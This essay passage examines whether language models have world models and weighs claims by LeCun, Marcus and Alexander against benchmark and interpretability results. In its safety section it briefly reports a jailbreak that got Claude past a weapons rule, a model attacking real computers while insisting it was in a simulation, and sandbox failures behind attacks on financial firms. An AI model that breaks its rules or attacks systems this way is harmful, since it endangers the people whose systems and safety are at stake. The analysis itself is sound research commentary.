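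Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) also compares language models with brains. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting what they will sense next. Someone who meets a tiger can make that prediction only by knowing facts about tigers, such as that they pounce. Nobody concludes from this that people merely predict sensations, so he thinks it is a mistake to say that language models merely predict words. The training task doesn't determine what a network does internally to succeed at it.

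His example from inside a language model is how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Anthropic's researchers found that it represents its position in the line as a curve in six dimensions, then rotates the curve to compare quantities. This shows that training on prediction can produce an orderly method that nobody designed, but counting characters is much simpler than predicting a tiger.

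The argument also doesn't establish how much a model will learn. Training rewards a better representation only if it improves the predictions, and the orbit transformer predicted planets' positions well without learning a law it could apply elsewhere. Knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough, improves predictions of very little text.

### Three versions of the claim

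"Language models have no world model" can mean at least three things, and each makes different predictions about the tests in earlier sections.

| Version | Prediction | A result that fits | A result that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model at all | Scores near chance wherever recall and shortcuts can't help | Multimodal models scored 52% to 56% on the main set of IntPhys 2 | GPT-6 Astra ordered about 83% of molecular pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds correctly |
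| Partial and unreliable models | Good scores in some subjects, and answers that change when only the presentation does | GPT-5.4 solved only 64.8% of the problems it had solved in text when they came as pictures | Hard to find |
| No model good enough to plan actions | Correct descriptions followed by failed actions | Claude Fable 5.2 completed 13 of 60 robot tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step network attack in 7 of 10 attempts |

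LeCun said in Seoul that a system has to predict the consequences of its actions whether it acts in "the real world or the digital world", so the network attack counts against the broad form of his claim even though it involves no physics. It would not count against a narrower claim about physical action.

The second version has the opposite weakness, because almost any mixture of good and bad scores fits it unless someone specifies in advance where the models will fail. Semakin and colleagues do this when they propose that language models judge molecules badly where scientific language is imprecise. Tests can show whether they are right.

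Whether a model is good enough to plan with also depends on the plan. A 12 cm error in predicting where a ball will land doesn't matter if the plan is to catch it in a bucket 30 cm wide, but it does if the plan is to catch it in a cup.

Critics switch between these versions. LeCun's "completely helpless" sounds like the first, but in his September lecture he granted that AI systems have a very basic kind of common sense. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he said they lack a *reliable* understanding of physical cause and effect, which is the second. Marcus writes both that language models lack world models and that they lack "robust" or "proper" ones. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it could be true even if a language model has a usable model of some subjects.

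### From errors to no world model

In 2022, Marcus and Alexander argued about whether a language model's mistakes show that it has no world model. Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis had collected questions that GPT-3 answered absurdly. Alexander asked a five-year-old the same questions. She got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. His point holds even with a sample of one child, because if she has a world model, then it is possible to have one and still get more than a quarter of such questions wrong.

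In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander refused because he expected the same thing. Finding the failures therefore couldn't have settled their argument.

A collection of mistakes is weak evidence that a system lacks a world model. Suppose one system has a partial world model and gets 70% of two-option questions right, while another guesses and gets 50%. A single error is only 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, times as likely from the guesser. Someone who keeps asking questions until they have ten errors will get them from either system. This takes about 33 questions on average with the first system and 20 with the second, but a list of the ten errors doesn't show how many questions were asked.

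Marcus could reply that the kind of mistake matters more than how many there are. He beat Grok 3 at a version of tic-tac-toe that used the letters y and z, and it kept playing after he had three in a row. A player keeping track of the board and the aim of the game should have noticed the win. This is better evidence of a missing world model than a wrong answer to an obscure question, because missing knowledge can't easily explain it. But it shows only that the model didn't use an adequate representation in that game. People also fail to apply rules they can state, though rarely in a game this simple.

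Errors from controlled tests support firmer conclusions. For example, Ferrara's text version of DominoBench showed that poor vision didn't cause most of the mistakes three Claude models made. Without tools, those models didn't reliably work out the benchmark's chains of events. This result doesn't show how well they represent molecules or laboratory procedures.

### From success to a world model

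It is just as easy to read too much into a model's successes. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* quotes the researcher Ashesh Rambachan warning that people see models do impressive things and assume they must have understood something about the world.

The network trained on Othello games shows that good results can mislead even when researchers examine a network's internal activity. It plays legal moves almost perfectly, and a linear probe can read the board from its activity with 99.5% accuracy. But Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) describes later work by students who found many small local rules in the network instead of one compact method. One rule, for instance, applies only to three particular squares after a move at A4, when two of them are already occupied. Some rules contradict each other or are wrong in certain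 positions, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. Such rules might be useless on a ten-by-ten board, while a person who knows the game would adapt at once.

Quanta Magazine compares the search for world models to the parable of the blind men who each feel one part of an elephant. Researchers hope to find a complete world model in a language model, but they find a few disconnected parts.

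In defence of the inference, enough rules of thumb can do much of what a model does, and people probably rely on a mixture of both too. Researchers have also shown that the Othello network uses its record of the board, because changing that record changes its moves in the expected way. This answers Marcus's objection, in *muddles about models*, to a study that found correlates of space and time inside language models. He argues that a correlation doesn't amount to a model of causes, which is a fair criticism of probes on their own, but less so of experiments that change the network's internal activity.

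Testing a system on unfamiliar cases can distinguish the two explanations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg write that the crucial question is often whether a system's good performance would extend beyond the kind of data in the test. By this standard, a high score on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence of a world model, and a good ranking of molecules with unpublished conformers is stronger evidence. Good performance in worlds with altered physical laws would be stronger still, because the usual rules of thumb give wrong answers there. Most models did worse in those worlds, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

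### From no world model to no danger

LeCun and Marcus both treat the lack of world models as a safety problem. At Brown, LeCun called acting without being able to predict the consequences "a very bad way to produce an action" and added that it "might be dangerous". Marcus cites a case in which someone got Claude to break an instruction against helping with weapons, and argues that Claude couldn't enforce the rule because it didn't connect the words to what they describe. But a model can break a rule for other reasons, such as training that rewards helpful answers.

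In October 2026, LeCun called the idea that AI will take over the world science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. A system too limited to seize power may still cause a serious accident.

The inference is strongest for long physical plans that a model carries out alone, because its mistakes accumulate. It is much weaker when an expert supplies the missing judgement or when the plan involves only computers.

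Alexander objects more generally with a story about alien archaeologists who study an AI that killed everyone. They conclude that it had no true intelligence and only matched patterns from the lives of conquerors in its training data. Even if they were right, it would make no difference to the victims. The story doesn't show that such an AI is likely, but it does show that deciding whether a system truly understands doesn't settle what it can do.

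LeCun regards the remaining danger as an engineering problem. The Chinese financial site JRJ reports that he blamed recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial companies on weak security expertise and flawed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to restrict software. He expects future systems to check each planned action against safety constraints before carrying it out. But such a check depends on correctly predicting the action's effects. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation while it attacked real computers, and an agent with the same false belief would also predict that its next action would hurt nobody.

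A better world model could reduce accidents, because an agent would more often predict when an action will injure someone. It would also make the agent more useful to anyone who wants to injure people. Which effect matters more depends on who controls the agent and what goals it pursues.

### What fast improvement shows

Marcus acknowledged in 2022 that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but saw "zero qualitative change". Alexander thought the improvement mattered more than Marcus did. If one model solves 20% of all reasoning problems and the next solves 40%, he asked, why shouldn't a later one solve them all? He didn't claim to know that it would, and was close to 50% confident in his theory of how such abilities develop.

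A rising average score can't settle whether models lack a world model, because it may hide a kind of problem on which they make no progress. Suppose 80 of 100 questions need only recall and 20 need a prediction about an unfamiliar situation. A model could improve from 40% to 80% without getting any of those 20 right. The choice of questions can also exaggerate progress. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested GPT-3 only on questions that an earlier version had got wrong, so the retest could reveal improvements but not new mistakes.

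Progress on problems that shortcuts can't solve is more informative. Memorising more text doesn't easily explain the rise in scores on molecular pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds. Yet GPT-6 Astra probably still overused the hydrogen-bond shortcut, so a model can improve its general judgement and still rely too much on a simple rule.

Fast improvement refutes any argument that treats a particular failure as a permanent limit. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's claim that text alone is not enough, because developers have also added images, training in reasoning and tools. It also doesn't show that the remaining failures will disappear as quickly. In 2022, Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. Marcus gave no comparable test for a qualitative change, though he wrote that he could retire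 if language models ever became good at understanding the physical and psychological world on their own.

### Models that run simulators

Marcus limited his claim to language models "on their own", making an exception for those combined with programs that follow explicit rules. The chess program Stockfish similarly combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with ordinary code that keeps track of the board and generates the legal moves. Marcus accepts that this combination has a world model.

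Whether a language model with a simulator has a world model depends on whether the simulator counts as part of the system. Suppose the language model uses a program that someone else wrote to predict where a ball rolling off a table on the Moon would land. The model and the program together meet LeCun's definition, because they take a state and an action and predict what follows. But the program's answer isn't evidence either way about whether the language model itself has a world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it, because their definition concerns a network's internal activity.

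The model contributes more if it writes the program itself, because it has to choose the equations, change gravity from 9.81 to 1.62 m/s² and judge that air resistance no longer matters. The program would then calculate a fall of 0.99 s and a landing point 1.49 m from the table. If the model left gravity unchanged, the program would give 0.61 m, even with correct arithmetic. Researchers could vary the situation and check whether the model makes the right changes to its code. Success would show that it knows how the situation works, even if it can't follow the motion without help.

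*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* argues that a model of the world is a tool, useful only to someone with the abilities needed to use it. Someone using a mechanical model of the solar system, for example, has to decide which planets matter to a question. Similarly, a language model has to recognise when it needs a simulation, describe the scene correctly and detect absurd results.

An estimate of what a system could do depends little on whether the network makes a prediction itself or uses a program to make it. It depends much more on whether a good program exists, and no good program predicts how a particular dish of cells will respond to a beginner's handling.
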